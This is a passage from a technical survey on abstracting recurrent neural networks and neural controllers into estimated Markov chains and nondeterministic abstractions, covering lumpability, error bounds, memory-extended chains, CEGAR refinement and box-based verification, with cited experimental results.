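$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \tfrac{\pi}{2} + w_k \pmod{2\pi}$$

where $w_k$ is random and lies between 0 and $\pi/10$. Each step is thus a quarter of a turn plus at most a twentieth. The position is a Markov chain, but the sequence of regions it visits is not. For instance, let $A_1$ be the quarter of the circle from 0 to $\pi/2$ and $A_2$ the rest. A point in $A_2$ can move to $A_1$ if it is near the end of the circle. A point that has just arrived from $A_1$ is never that far along, since two steps from $A_1$ cover at most 0.6 of a turn and end inside $A_2$. So

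$$\mathbb{P}[x_{k+1} \in A_1 \mid x_k \in A_2] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{P}[x_{k+2} \in A_1 \mid x_{k+1} \in A_2,\, x_k \in A_1] = 0.$$

In the long run the point spends equal time in all parts of the circle, and the estimated probability of moving from $A_2$ to $A_1$ is $1/3$. The chain uses that value even when the point has just left $A_1$ and the true probability is zero.

### Networks that implement a finite automaton

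An important exception is a recurrent network that has learned to behave like a finite automaton, with a separate region of hidden states for each of the automaton's states. If each symbol sends each region well inside a single region, cells that match the regions are lumpable for any independent input. Small changes to the weights don't alter which region follows which, so this lumpability is not the fragile coincidence that Gurvits and Ledoux's result describes.

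The clustering hypothesis is the idea that the hidden states of trained networks form clusters of this kind. In *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (2023), Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues tested it on 59 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a finite automaton can recognise. They knew the correct automaton for each language, so they could run it alongside the network and label every hidden state with the automaton's current state. They analysed 1,350 networks of four types, all at least 80% accurate.

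Logistic regression, which had access to the labels, separated the hidden states perfectly in 91% of the networks, so most networks encoded the automaton's state in a simple form. Clustering, which has no labels, did less well. With eight times as many clusters as automaton states, every k-means cluster contained hidden states for only one automaton state in 58% of the networks. Mean shift achieved this in almost all the networks at its finest setting, but it produced up to 1,500 clusters from about 2,500 hidden states, so it hardly grouped anything.

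Networks with gated recurrent units (GRUs) gave the cleanest clusters, and simple ReLU networks gave the least clean. In the three networks that Muškardin and colleagues followed through training, the clusters became cleaner as accuracy rose. They conclude that the hypothesis holds in most cases but isn't enough on its own for safety-critical uses such as autonomous driving.

Even the 58% figure is optimistic for estimated chains, because a cluster that belongs to a single automaton state needn't be a lumpable cell. When several clusters share one automaton state, a symbol may send different members of a cluster to different clusters of the next state. The frequencies between clusters would then have the same fault as before, even though the automaton behind them is exact. Muškardin and colleagues recovered the correct automata from their perfect clusterings, but only after merging redundant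 states.

Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) had earlier found a looser match between hidden states and automaton states in *Representing Formal Languages*. They trained networks on about 500 regular languages and tried to read the state of the smallest correct automaton from the network's hidden state. Accuracy was not very high and fell as the automata grew, but it became high once they merged a few of the automaton's states into "superstates". In a language of simple email addresses, for example, two states that both match a run of the letters a to d were hard to tell apart, apparently because the network processed such runs the same way wherever they occurred. Merging states can make an automaton nondeterministic, and it may then accept spurious words, which are strings outside the language. Training may explain part of the difference between the two studies, since Michalenko and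 colleagues used 1,000 strings per language and Muškardin and colleagues used 50,000.

All of these experiments used languages for which a finite automaton exists. *Representation Beyond Finite States*, by Wiles, Blair and Bodén, describes how recurrent networks can also learn to process languages that no finite automaton can recognise. If a network does this correctly at every length, no finite partition of its state space can both predict the output and ensure that states in the same cell move to the same next cell on each symbol, because such a partition would itself be a finite automaton for the language. No correct automaton is known for natural language, so nobody can run the same test there.

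### Kolen's objection

An extracted machine may reflect the extraction method more than the network. Kolen (1993) already raised this concern in *Fool's Gold*, arguing that sensitivity to initial conditions and discrete measurements can cause extraction methods to return "illusory finite state descriptions".

Sensitivity to initial conditions means that nearby hidden states move apart exponentially fast. The doubling rule above has this property. Two numbers that agree in their first 20 binary digits visit the same cells for 20 steps, but after that their paths may be unrelated. In a network with this sensitivity, two hidden states in the same cell can end up in different cells after the same inputs, so the extracted machine looks nondeterministic even though the network is deterministic.

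Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested how much this matters in practice. For each of the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of simple regular languages over 0 and 1, they trained ten networks from random initial hidden states and extracted automata using 3 to 15 clusters. The share of extractions that gave a fully correct automaton averaged 75% and ranged from 50% to 100% depending on the grammar. Failures were common with few clusters, when states with different successors fell into the same cluster. With enough clusters, the initial hidden state made little difference.

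This is good evidence that sensitivity is not a serious obstacle for networks well trained on simple grammars. It doesn't resolve the other half of Kolen's objection, about discrete measurements, because the researchers could tell that an extraction was correct only because they already knew the right automaton.

The alarm network shows why that knowledge matters. Cutting its hidden states at $1/2$ and $3/4$ gives a deterministic three-state machine that counts consecutive 1s up to two. Adding a cut at $7/8$ gives a four-state machine that counts up to three. Each further cut of this kind adds a state, and every one of these partitions is lumpable when the inputs are independent. The transitions therefore give no basis for choosing one machine over another, and the number of states depends only on how many cuts the observer made. The output layer does provide a basis. The alarm goes off at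 $1023/1024$, so the smallest of these machines that predicts it correctly has eleven states.

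## Confidence intervals, longer memory and error bounds for an estimated chain

An estimated chain has sampling error from finite data and aggregation error from merging hidden states. Standard statistical methods give good bounds on sampling error, provided the recorded process is a Markov chain. Bounds on aggregation error also exist, but they are hard to compute for a neural network and often too loose to use.

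### How much data a transition probability needs

Suppose the recordings contain $n$ departures from a cell, and each departure goes to a certain next cell with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed frequency $\hat p$ then satisfies

$$\mathbb{P}\left(|\hat p - p| > \eta\right) \le \delta \quad \text{whenever} \quad n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\eta^2}.$$

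Computer scientists call such a guarantee "probably approximately correct" (PAC), because the estimate is within $\eta$ of the truth with probability at least $1 - \delta$. For $\eta = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula requires 18,445 departures. Frequencies near 0 or 1 vary less than frequencies near $1/2$, so a sharper bound that takes the frequency into account requires only about 10,600 departures if the frequency is near $1/6$. To make the guarantee hold for all $m$ cells at once, one can replace $\delta$ with $\delta/m$, which increases the required number of departures only slightly.

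Rare cells largely determine how much data is needed, because each cell needs its own $n$ departures. With a fair coin, the alarm network spends one step in 1,024 in "alarm", so collecting 18,445 departures from that cell takes about 19 million tosses. On DeepStellar's finest grid, one of the digit networks had about 1.1 recorded departures per cell, and with a single departure the 95% interval runs from 0 to 1.

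Small errors in the transition probabilities can also cause large errors in the answer. For example, a system that leaves a state with probability 0.001 for "good" and 0.001 for "bad", and otherwise stays there, ends up in "bad" half the time. If the estimates are 0.0015 and 0.0005, each is off by only 0.0005, but the estimated chain gives "bad" a probability of $1/4$. To bound this error in general, let $\eta$ now be the largest total error in any state's transition probabilities, and let $c$ be the smallest probability, over all undecided states, of reaching a decided one within $\ell$ steps. (A state is undecided if the system hasn't reached the target yet and still can.) The estimated probability of ever reaching the target is then off by less than $\ell\eta/c$. In the example, this bound is $0.001/0.002 = 0.5$, twice the actual error.

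That bound holds only if the estimated chain allows exactly the transitions that the real one allows. The system's designer may know which transitions are possible, but someone who only has recordings of a network usually doesn't. Also, no finite sample guarantees a chain that is accurate for every formula of linear temporal logic, a common language for properties of whole runs, because even a tiny error in one transition makes the chain inaccurate for some formulas about long enough runs.

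*Minimax Learning of Ergodic Markov Chains* (Wolfer and Kontorovich, 2019) shows that if the data are one long sequence instead of many separate runs, the required length must also depend on two properties of the unknown chain. These are the share of time it spends in its least visited state and the spectral gap, which measures how quickly the chain's state stops depending on where it started. Many bounds for dependent data contain constants of this kind, which are unknown in practice. *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains* (Karagulyan, 2025) bounds a version of the spectral gap from the data when the number of states is finite, which gives a guarantee with no unknown constants. It still assumes that the data come from a Markov chain.

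### What goes wrong when the cells are not a Markov chain

Successive departures from the same state are independent draws from the same distribution in a Markov chain, but they may not be in a sequence of cells. The network from the previous section that tracks whether the number of 1s is even or odd is an example. If its input repeats the last symbol nine times in ten, the network switches between its two states in bursts. The standard deviation of the overall switching frequency across recordings is then three times what it would be with independent steps, so a textbook 95% interval would contain the long-run value of $1/2$ only about half the time.

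Dependence of this kind is a sampling problem that longer recordings or wider intervals can deal with. The counter from the previous section has a problem that neither can fix. Its "running" cell contains three hidden states, and the counter needs three moves forward to reach the error. The dependence here makes the frequency vary less than usual, so the Hoeffding interval around the long-run value of $1/6$ is valid and wider than necessary. The table shows 95% intervals for an observed frequency of exactly $1/6$.

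| Departures from "running" | Probability of an error per step | Resulting probability of an error within three steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 to 0.30 | 0.09 to 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 to 0.21 | 0.33 to 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 0.153 to 0.180 | 0.39 to 0.45 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.165 to 0.168 | 0.418 to 0.424 |

The true probability of an error within three steps is 0.125. With 100 departures, the interval in the last column includes this value, but only because the interval is so wide. From 1,000 departures on, the interval excludes it, and more data only narrows the interval around a wrong value.

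Merging states leaves some answers unchanged. One is how often runs end in an error, with no time limit, provided every run is recorded from start to finish. Between the start and the end of a run, the network leaves each cell exactly as often as it enters it. The estimated chain reproduces these flows on average, so the share of its runs that reach each outcome is the same as in the recordings.

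To see this on a variant of the counter, let each token either move the network one state forward or end the text, with probability $1/2$ each. A run reaches the error with probability $1/8$. The frequencies from "running" converge to $1/14$ for the error, $1/2$ for the end of the text and $3/7$ for staying. According to the chain, the share of runs that eventually reach the error is

$$\frac{1/14}{1/14 + 1/2} = \frac18,$$

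which is correct, although the chain gives an error at the very first step a probability of $1/14$ when it is impossible. The PAC bound therefore applies to this question, with $n$ as the number of independent runs, whether or not the cells are lumpable. But the chain's answer is always the same as the share of recorded runs that ended in an error, so one could simply count those runs and skip the chain. The same balance of flows explains why the chain for the original counter got the average time to the error right.

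### Bounding the aggregation error

Bounding the aggregation error requires knowing how much the hidden states in a cell can differ. The usual measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose that for every cell $i$ and every hidden state in it, the network's probabilities for the next cell are within $\varepsilon$ of the chain's probabilities from $i$ in this measure.

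Now start the network and the chain in the same cell. If two distributions are within $\varepsilon$ of each other, it is possible to draw from both at once so that the results differ with probability at most $\varepsilon$. As long as the network and the chain are in the same cell, we can therefore pair their next moves so that they separate with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The probability that they have separated by step $k$ is at most $1 - (1-\varepsilon)^k$. For any event $E$ that concerns only the first $k$ steps,

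$$\left|\mathbb{P}_{\text{network}}(E) - \mathbb{P}_{\text{chain}}(E)\right| \le 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^k \le k\varepsilon.$$

If sampling error puts the chain's probabilities a further $\eta$ away in total variation, the bound becomes $k(\varepsilon + \eta)$. More data can bring $\eta$ close to zero but does not change $\varepsilon$.

For the counter, the chain's error probability of $1/6$ per step is furthest from the true value at $h_2$, where the true value is $1/2$. So $\varepsilon = 1/3$, and at three steps the simple bound $k\varepsilon$ reaches 1, which is uninformative. The sharper bound of 0.70 is also uninformative, because the chain's answer is 0.42 and a margin of 0.70 on either side covers everything from 0 to 1. The actual gap is about 0.30. Setting the chain's error probability to $1/4$ instead of the observed frequency would reduce $\varepsilon$ to $1/4$, and the simple bound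 would become uninformative at four steps instead of three.

Smaller cells don't necessarily reduce $\varepsilon$. If the input is a fair coin, each hidden state moves to any given cell with probability 0, $1/2$ or 1. Two hidden states in the same cell therefore have either identical transition probabilities or probabilities that differ by at least $1/2$ for some destination cell. If they differ, any single set of probabilities is off by at least $1/4$ for one of the two states. So $\varepsilon$ is either zero or at least $1/4$, however fine the partition. With a large vocabulary of rare tokens, $\varepsilon$ can shrink more gradually. But if one token has a probability of 0.9 and sends two members of a cell to different cells, $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.4.

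Michel and Siegle (2024), in *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains*, give a more refined bound for systems with finitely many states. Let $P$ be the transition matrix of the full system and $\Pi$ that of the small chain. A third matrix, $A$, spreads the probability of each cell over its states in fixed proportions. After $k$ steps, the difference between the approximate distribution $\tilde p_k$ and the true one $p_k$ satisfies

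$$\|\tilde p_k - p_k\|_1 \le \|\pi_0 A - p_0\|_1 + k\,\|\Pi A - A P\|_\infty.$$

The first term is the error in the starting distribution. The second measures the difference between taking a step in the small chain and then spreading the result over the states, and spreading first and then taking a step in the real chain. The norm on the left is the sum of absolute differences, which is twice the total variation distance.

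For the counter, it makes sense to divide "running" equally among its three states, since runs spend two steps in each on average. In total variation, the bound is then $2/3 + k/9$, which also reaches 1 at three steps. The $2/3$ is there because the counter always begins in $h_0$, while the small chain's starting distribution gives all three states equal probability. If runs began in one of the three states uniformly at random, the bound would be $k/9$, which stays below 1, and so is informative, up to the eighth step.

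Michel and Siegle also prove that earlier bounds of this type are tight in general, so improving them requires more information about the system. Sonnentag's bachelor's thesis, *Finding the Smallest Possible Exact Aggregation of a Markov Chain* (2025), applies the same bound to reduced models that need not be Markov chains. When such a model is exact, it has the smallest possible size. The bound can be tight here too, but the method is slow.

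All of these calculations use the full matrix $P$, which is too large to use for a recurrent network because a hidden state of 128 32-bit numbers has up to $2^{4096}$ possible values. Estimating $\varepsilon$ from recordings doesn't work either, because the largest difference among the recorded hidden states is only a lower bound on the largest difference in the whole cell. An upper bound requires computing where each token can send every hidden state in the cell. That computation could also be used to keep a guaranteed range for each transition probability, as interval Markov models do, instead of a single $\varepsilon$.

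In some fields, the structure of the problem makes it possible to bound $\varepsilon$. *On the lumpability of tree-valued Markov chains* (Alves, Saporito and Carvalho, 2024) studies random walks over possible evolutionary trees, where each step cuts off a branch and reattaches it elsewhere. Biologists often track only whether the tree contains a particular group of species, which divides the trees into two cells. The resulting two-cell process is not exactly lumpable, but the paper bounds the largest difference between trees in the same cell by counting each tree's neighbours. A trained network can't be bounded this way, because its transitions depend on weights that follow no known pattern.

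### Chains that remember several cells

Another way to reduce aggregation error is to let the chain look further back. In a chain with memory $\ell$, each state is the list of the last $\ell$ cells, and the estimate for the next one is

$$\hat P(j \mid i_1 \dots i_\ell) = \frac{N(i_1 \dots i_\ell\, j)}{N(i_1 \dots i_\ell)},$$

where $N$ counts how often a list occurs in the recordings. An ordinary estimated chain has memory 1. The current cell together with the previous ones can narrow down where in the cell the hidden state lies, which is why memory 2 repaired the spurious and missing words in one of the previous section's examples.

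Longer memory needs much more data. With $m$ cells and memory $\ell$, there are up to $m^{\ell+1}$ probabilities to estimate. For the 595 cells that DeepSpeech visited on one of DeepStellar's grids, memory 2 gives up to 211 million probabilities. In practice, lengthening the memory replaces some aggregation error with sampling error.

Longer memory can still be a better use of parameters than smaller cells. Banse and colleagues (2025) compared two models of a noisy two-dimensional linear system, one with 729 cells and memory 1 and the other with 81 cells and memory 2, so each had 531,441 transition probabilities. The model with fewer cells and more memory approximated the true distribution better. They estimated each model from a trajectory of only 100,000 steps, about one step for every five probabilities, so sampling error probably affected both.

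On the counter, longer memory helps but never makes the chain exact. If the network has stayed in "running" so far, the probability of an error at step $t$ is

$$\frac{(t-1)(t-2)}{2(t^2 - t + 2)}.$$

These are the rising probabilities from the previous section, which approach $1/2$ without reaching it. A chain with memory $\ell$ is in the same state at every step where its whole memory is "running", so it uses one average probability for all of those steps. That average is $1/6$ for memory 1, $1/5$ for memory 2, $1/4$ for memory 3 and $7/24$ for memory 4. The true probability differs from one step to the next, however long the memory is.

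To decide when the memory is long enough, Banse and colleagues proposed in 2022 lengthening it until the model stops changing much. They measured the change by the total probability of the words that one model allows and the other doesn't. On the counter, this rule stops at memory 4, because the models with memory 3 and memory 4 allow the same words. These are the words that the counter really produces, but their probabilities in the memory-4 chain are still wrong. The chain's probability of an error within four steps is 0.38, when the true value is 0.31. Its probability that the network is still running after 20 steps is 0.25%, about twelve times the true value.

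The counter is simple enough for a four-state Markov chain to describe it perfectly, but a list of identical cells doesn't show how many times the network has moved forward.

### The theorems about longer memory

The 2022 paper also contains a convergence theorem for systems in which a continuous function determines each next state from the current one, within a closed and bounded set of states. The system must also be "observable", which means that any two runs that visit the same cells forever get closer and closer to each other. The theorem assumes that the transition probabilities are known exactly. Under these conditions, the chain with memory $\ell$ behaves like the original system with a small random disturbance at each step, and the largest possible disturbance shrinks to zero as $\ell$ grows. This is because a longer list of cells confines the state of an observable system to a smaller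 region, so replacing the state with a random point in that region changes it only slightly.

A small nudge can still have a large effect if the system is sensitive to initial conditions, as the doubling rule from the previous section is. The theorem doesn't rule out spurious words at any particular $\ell$. The paper says that representing the original system without error may require infinite memory.

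*Data-driven memory-dependent abstractions of dynamical systems via a Cantor-Kantorovich metric* (Banse, Romao and colleagues, 2024) extends the memory only where it makes the most difference. The algorithm starts with single cells, tries lengthening each list of cells by one, builds the resulting chain and keeps the change that alters the model most. The paper also proves a property that resembles soundness, namely that every sequence of cells the system produces with positive probability also has positive probability in the chain.

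This inclusion again assumes exact probabilities, so it fails if the recordings miss a possible transition. It also requires the system's update to be reversible, with exactly one predecessor for each state, and the initial sampling distribution to give every block of the partition a positive probability. The proof also relies on the update never mapping a region of positive probability to a set of probability zero. ReLU networks routinely break both conditions on the update. In the alarm network, for instance, an input of 0 sends every hidden state between 0 and 1 to 0.

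Neither theorem covers a network that reads text, because its next hidden state depends on the next word as well as on the current hidden state. One could include the text source in the state, but then the conditions would have to hold for the source too. A network with constant input comes closer to meeting the conditions. Its update is continuous, and its hidden states stay bounded if the activation function is bounded, but observability would still need to be checked for the chosen clusters. Text generation at temperature zero fails the continuity condition, because a tiny change in the hidden state can change which token is most probable.

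The 2025 paper by Banse and colleagues does allow randomness, and it bounds the total variation distance between the true distribution of the state and the one the chain predicts. For memory 1, the bound after $k$ steps is the smaller of two expressions:

$$d_0 + \frac{1 - \kappa^k}{1 - \kappa}\, a\, \|v_0\| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \kappa^k\, \|v_0\|.$$

Here $d_0$ is the error at the start, and $\kappa$, which is less than 1, measures how slowly the effect of the system's starting point fades. The constant $a$ depends largely on how badly the cells represent the system's slowest patterns of change. The factor $\|v_0\|$ is at least 1 and grows as the starting distribution becomes less like the long-run one. The first expression grows with $k$ as errors accumulate, while the second shrinks because the system and the chain both approach the same long-run distribution.

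This bound holds only if the system has a unique long-run distribution, approaches it from its starting point, and meets a further condition on its rates of forgetting. The counter has such a distribution, in which it is always in the error state. But the paper calculates the chain's transition probabilities from that distribution, in which the counter is never in "running", so the probabilities that matter, those of transitions from "running", are undefined.

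A network that reads separate texts doesn't reach a long-run distribution within any one of them. One could create such a distribution by drawing texts at random, stringing them together and resetting the network between them. If the texts average 20 words, the network spends one step in 20 at its starting point, and $\|v_0\|$ is $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5. With $\kappa = 0.9$, the second expression falls below 1 only at the 15th step, when most of an average text is over. The further condition is also in doubt. Banse and colleagues note that it holds for systems in which the influence of the starting point fades fast enough and which look the same when run backwards, but text doesn't look the same backwards, so the condition would need a separate proof.

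The paper says that its bounds often exceed 1, the largest possible total variation distance, even for systems that meet every assumption. It also leaves open how much data the method needs.

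## Nondeterministic abstractions that cover every run

Bounding the aggregation error of an estimated chain requires knowing where every hidden state in a cell can go. The same knowledge is enough to build a nondeterministic abstraction, which leaves out the probabilities and records only which cells can follow which. The three-cell arrow model of the alarm network in the first section is an example.

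### The rule for drawing arrows

As before, $\delta(h, x)$ is the hidden state that follows $h$ on input $x$. The abstraction has an arrow from cell $A$ to cell $B$ whenever at least one hidden state in $A$ and one allowed input lead into $B$:

$$A \to B \quad \text{if } \delta(h, x) \in B \text{ for some } h \in A \text{ and some allowed } x.$$

The abstraction starts in the cell that contains the network's starting vector. Computer scientists call this an existential abstraction because a single suitable hidden state is enough for an arrow.

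We can prove by induction that every run of the network has a matching run in the abstraction. Let the network pass through $h_0, h_1, h_2, \dots$ on the allowed inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$, and let $C(h)$ be the cell that contains $h$. The abstraction starts in $C(h_0)$. Suppose the matching run has reached $C(h_t)$. The allowed input $x_{t+1}$ takes the network from $h_t$ to $h_{t+1}$, so by the rule there is an arrow from $C(h_t)$ to $C(h_{t+1})$, and the matching run can continue to $C(h_{t+1})$. In standard terminology, the abstraction "simulates" the network.

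The proof holds if the cells cover every reachable hidden state and the abstraction includes every arrow required by the rule. It doesn't require lumpable cells or any assumption about how often each input occurs. Extra arrows don't invalidate the proof, so if it's too hard to work out exactly which cells can follow a given cell, one can draw every arrow that can't be ruled out.

### Which properties carry over

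If no run of the abstraction reaches a cell containing a bad hidden state, the network can't reach a bad hidden state either, because the matching abstract run would reach its cell. The same argument works for any property that every run must have, such as "no alarm in the first nine steps" or "every run eventually reaches the goal". The only complication is that some hidden states in a cell may have the desired property while others don't. In *Learning on Abstract Domains*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) treat a statement as true of a cell only if it is true of everything in the cell.

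A run that exists in the abstraction may not exist in the network, because an arrow into a cell and an arrow out of it may rely on different hidden states in that cell. The network may be able to go from $A$ to $B$ and from $B$ to $C$, but not one after the other. *Neural Abstractions* (Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, 2023) therefore proves that a system is safe if its abstraction is safe, but points out that a system may be safe even if its abstraction is unsafe. "It is always possible to return to the start" may also hold in the abstraction but not in the network, since it claims that a certain run exists from every state.

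"Eventually" properties do carry over, but they can be hard to prove. If the alarm network receives a 1 at every step, the alarm goes off at the tenth step. The three-cell abstraction has an arrow from "middle" to itself, because $1/2$ leads to $3/4$, so it allows a run that stays in "middle" forever without setting off the alarm.

The abstraction loses probabilities because an arrow shows only that a step is possible. A token that occurs half the time and one that occurs once in a billion steps produce the same kind of arrow. Adding probabilities to the arrows would bring back the estimated chain's aggregation error, because the cells are usually not lumpable.

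### Removing spurious runs

The counter from the earlier sections makes an error on its third move forward. Its nondeterministic abstraction depends on the cells as follows.

| Cells besides "error" | Arrows between different cells | Earliest error |
|---|---|---|
| $\{h_0, h_1, h_2\}$ | to error | step 1 |
| $\{h_0, h_1\}$, $\{h_2\}$ | $\{h_0, h_1\}$ to $\{h_2\}$, $\{h_2\}$ to error | step 2 |
| $\{h_0\}$, $\{h_1\}$, $\{h_2\}$ | $h_0$ to $h_1$, $h_1$ to $h_2$, $h_2$ to error | step 3 |

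Every cell also has an arrow to itself. With one cell, the abstraction allows an error at the first step, as the estimated chain does. The abstraction can allow an error that is impossible, but it never rules out one that can happen. The estimated chain can make both mistakes.

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) finds suitable cells without requiring us to choose them in advance. It starts with a few large cells and splits them where a proof fails. Suppose we want to prove that the counter makes no error in its first two steps. With one cell, the model checker finds a run that goes straight to the error. This run is spurious, because no token takes the network from $h_0$ to the error. The abstraction allows it because $h_2$ can move to the error, so we give $h_2$ its own cell. The model checker then finds a run through $\{h_0, h_1\}$ and $\{h_2\}$ to the error. This is spurious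 too, because only $h_1$ can move to $h_2$, so we separate $h_0$ from $h_1$. The three-cell abstraction has no run to the error in two steps, which proves the property. If we were instead trying to prove that the counter never makes an error, the model checker would now return the run $h_0, h_1, h_2$, error. The network follows this run when it reads three forward tokens, so the error is real.

For larger systems, the splits have to be automatic. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) automates them for networks that choose actions in planning problems, such as stacking blocks. A state is a list of bounded whole numbers, and two states share a cell if they satisfy the same subset of a given set of conditions, each of which is something like $x \ge 3$. To decide whether to draw an arrow from one cell to another, a solver looks for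 a state in the first where the network chooses an action that leads to the second. Each search involves only one copy of the network, whereas unrolling needs more.

When the abstraction contains a run to an unsafe state, the algorithm first ignores the network and checks whether the same sequence of actions could lead from a permitted start to an unsafe state. If it could, the solver returns one concrete path, and the algorithm runs the network on each state along it. If the network chooses the required action every time, the failure is real. Otherwise, the network chooses a different action in some state $s$ on the path. The arrow for the required action must then come from another state $s_w$ in the same cell, and the algorithm adds conditions that separate the two states. For example, if $x$ is 2 in $s$ and 5 in $s_w$, it adds the condition $x < 5$. It also adds the conditions that earlier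 states on the path must meet for the new condition to hold, so that the abstraction can track the difference from the start.

Checking one concrete path per round can miss a real failure that begins in a different state. But every round separates at least two states that shared a cell, and there are finitely many states, so the algorithm eventually finds either a proof or a real failure. This guarantee does not extend to recurrent networks with real-valued hidden states, and Bollig's undecidability result shows that no algorithm can settle every case.

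Vinzent and colleagues tested the method on 27 networks with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons each. With a limit of 12 hours per network, the better of their two ways of splitting cells proved 14 networks safe, found real failures in six and ran out of time on the other seven. The general-purpose model checker nuXmv found failures in the same six networks, sometimes much faster, but didn't prove any network safe. The successful proofs took between 9 seconds and almost 12 hours. Earlier experiments by the same group suggest that the times vary so much because having few conditions leaves large cells that make each solver search hard, while having many conditions creates too many cells. The practical limit was around 80 conditions, with some exceptions.

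*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends the method to environments with known probabilities, such as the chance that an attempt to move a block fails. The abstraction keeps these probabilities and takes the worst case over everything else, which gives an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state. A counterexample then often needs more than one run. For example, showing that the counter makes an error within four fair coin tosses with probability above 0.3 requires all four runs that do so, one with probability $1/8$ and three with probability $1/16$. These runs must also be possible from the same starting state, so a counterexample found in the abstraction can be false even if each of its runs is possible separately. In experiments, the method produced informative bounds where standard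 probabilistic model checkers solved almost nothing.

### Computing the arrows for a neural update

A cell of a recurrent network usually contains far too many hidden states to try one by one. The simplest solution is to enclose the cell in a box, with a lower bound $l_j$ and an upper bound $u_j$ for each neuron $j$. For a fixed input $x$, the value of neuron $i$ before the activation function then lies between

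$$\sum_j \min(W_{ij} l_j, W_{ij} u_j) + (Ux + b)_i \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_j \max(W_{ij} l_j, W_{ij} u_j) + (Ux + b)_i.$$

ReLU and tanh never decrease as their input grows, so applying them to the two ends of each input's range gives bounds on the new hidden state. These bounds form another box, and the abstraction gets an arrow to every cell that this box touches.

In the alarm network, the "middle" cell runs from $1/2$ to $1023/1024$. An input of 1 sends it to the range from $3/4$ to $2047/2048$, which overlaps both "middle" and "alarm". An input of 0 sends the whole cell to 0, which is in "low". This gives the three arrows from "middle" in the sound model from the first section.

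With more neurons, boxes can produce arrows that the rule doesn't require. Suppose a network has two neurons, and each neuron's new value is the average of the two previous values. If both values start between 0 and 1, the outputs lie on the diagonal of the unit square where the two values are equal, but the smallest box containing them is the whole square. If the cells are the four quarters of the square, the network can reach only two of them, but the box touches all four. The abstraction is still sound, but less precise than it would be with tighter shapes such as polyhedra.

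The calculation has to cover every allowed input token, so with 50,000 allowed tokens, each cell needs 50,000 boxes. Putting a single box around all the vectors that represent the tokens takes much less computation but gives more spurious arrows.

### Neural controllers trained on boxes

Controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to earn rewards, are a good test of box abstractions. Such a controller reads the state of a physical system, such as the position and speed of a car, and chooses an action. Known equations of motion then give the next state. Like a hidden state, the physical state carries over from step to step, but it consists of only a few numbers.

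The main difficulty is that the network may choose different actions for different states in the same cell. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) bounds the network's output over a box and keeps splitting the box until, in each piece, the network either always or never chooses a given action, or the piece reaches a minimum size. Jin and colleagues avoid the problem by using a network that takes the cell's boundaries as input instead of the exact state, so it chooses the same action for the whole cell. One evaluation gives that action, and only the equations of motion need bounds.

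One example is a car in a valley that has to build up speed to climb a hill. In one cell, the position is between 0 and 0.2 and the speed is between 0 and 0.02. Suppose that after one step of acceleration, the position is between 0.11 and 0.39 and the speed is between 0.015 and 0.025. Each range overlaps two intervals, so the cell gets arrows to four cells. Repeating this from the starting cell until no new cells appear gives the full abstraction. The table shows results without disturbances.

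| Task | Property | Cells explored | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | angle stays within 90° | 1,100 | 2 seconds | proved |
| Pendulum | if the angle is zero or negative, the angular velocity is later at least zero | 1,100 | 2 seconds | not proved |
| Car in a valley | car reaches the goal | 1.3 million | 19 minutes | proved |
| Pole on a cart | pole and cart stay within limits | 10 million | 4.1 hours | no failure found |
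| Four cars in a row | no collision | 10 million | 6.0 hours | no failure found |

The last two searches aren't proofs, because they stopped at a preset limit of 10 million cells and the unexplored cells could contain a failure. Jin and colleagues attribute the failed pendulum proof to the boxes, since the successor box touched a cell with negative angular velocity as well as the correct cell. Widening each successor box is an easy way to include disturbances, but it adds cells. For the car, allowing the position to be off by 0.0001 at each step raised the number of cells to 3.9 million and the time to about an hour.

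Smaller cells can turn a failed proof into a successful one. For the pole on a cart, Jin and colleagues also tried a slightly looser limit on the pole's angle. The abstraction with the coarsest of four grids contained a failure, but after they divided the cart's position ten times more finely, the proof succeeded with 510,000 cells in 13 minutes. However, they trained a new controller for each grid, so a better controller may explain part of the success.

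*Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2022) builds the rounding into a fixed first layer of the network. Its tool, BBReach, tracks boxes through time instead of constructing the whole abstraction. At each step it cuts the current boxes along the cell boundaries, runs the network once per piece to get an action, computes where each piece goes and merges neighbouring results. Merging makes the boxes a little larger but keeps their number from growing rapidly.

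BBReach verified all 28 test cases, which had between two and six state variables. Polar, a tool that analyses the network's internal calculations, verified 24. Verisig 2.0, another such tool, verified 11, but it doesn't support ReLU, which half of the cases used. BBReach analysed specially trained networks while the other tools analysed ordinary ones, so the comparison is not exact. BBReach's clearest advantage is that its running time hardly depends on the size of the network. On the task with six variables, it took about 15 seconds for both a small and a large tanh network, while Verisig 2.0 took 113 seconds for the small one and 2,617 seconds for the large one.

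The same trick would work especially well in a recurrent network. If the update used only the cell of the previous hidden state, each input would send the whole cell to a single new hidden state. The cells would then be lumpable for any independent inputs, and the abstraction would have no spurious runs. But the network would lose all information finer than its cells, and existing networks would need retraining. Some researchers go further and repeat training, verification and splitting until the proof succeeds. Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Reinfier and Reintrainer*, criticise training with verification in the loop as inefficient and hard to deploy, and say the resulting controllers perform worse than they could.

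The number of state variables is a more basic limit, because the number of grid cells grows exponentially with it. Abate and colleagues note that the largest model in the field's annual verification competition had seven variables, while even the smallest hidden state in DeepStellar's experiments had 128.

### Why the cells of an estimated chain are a poor fit

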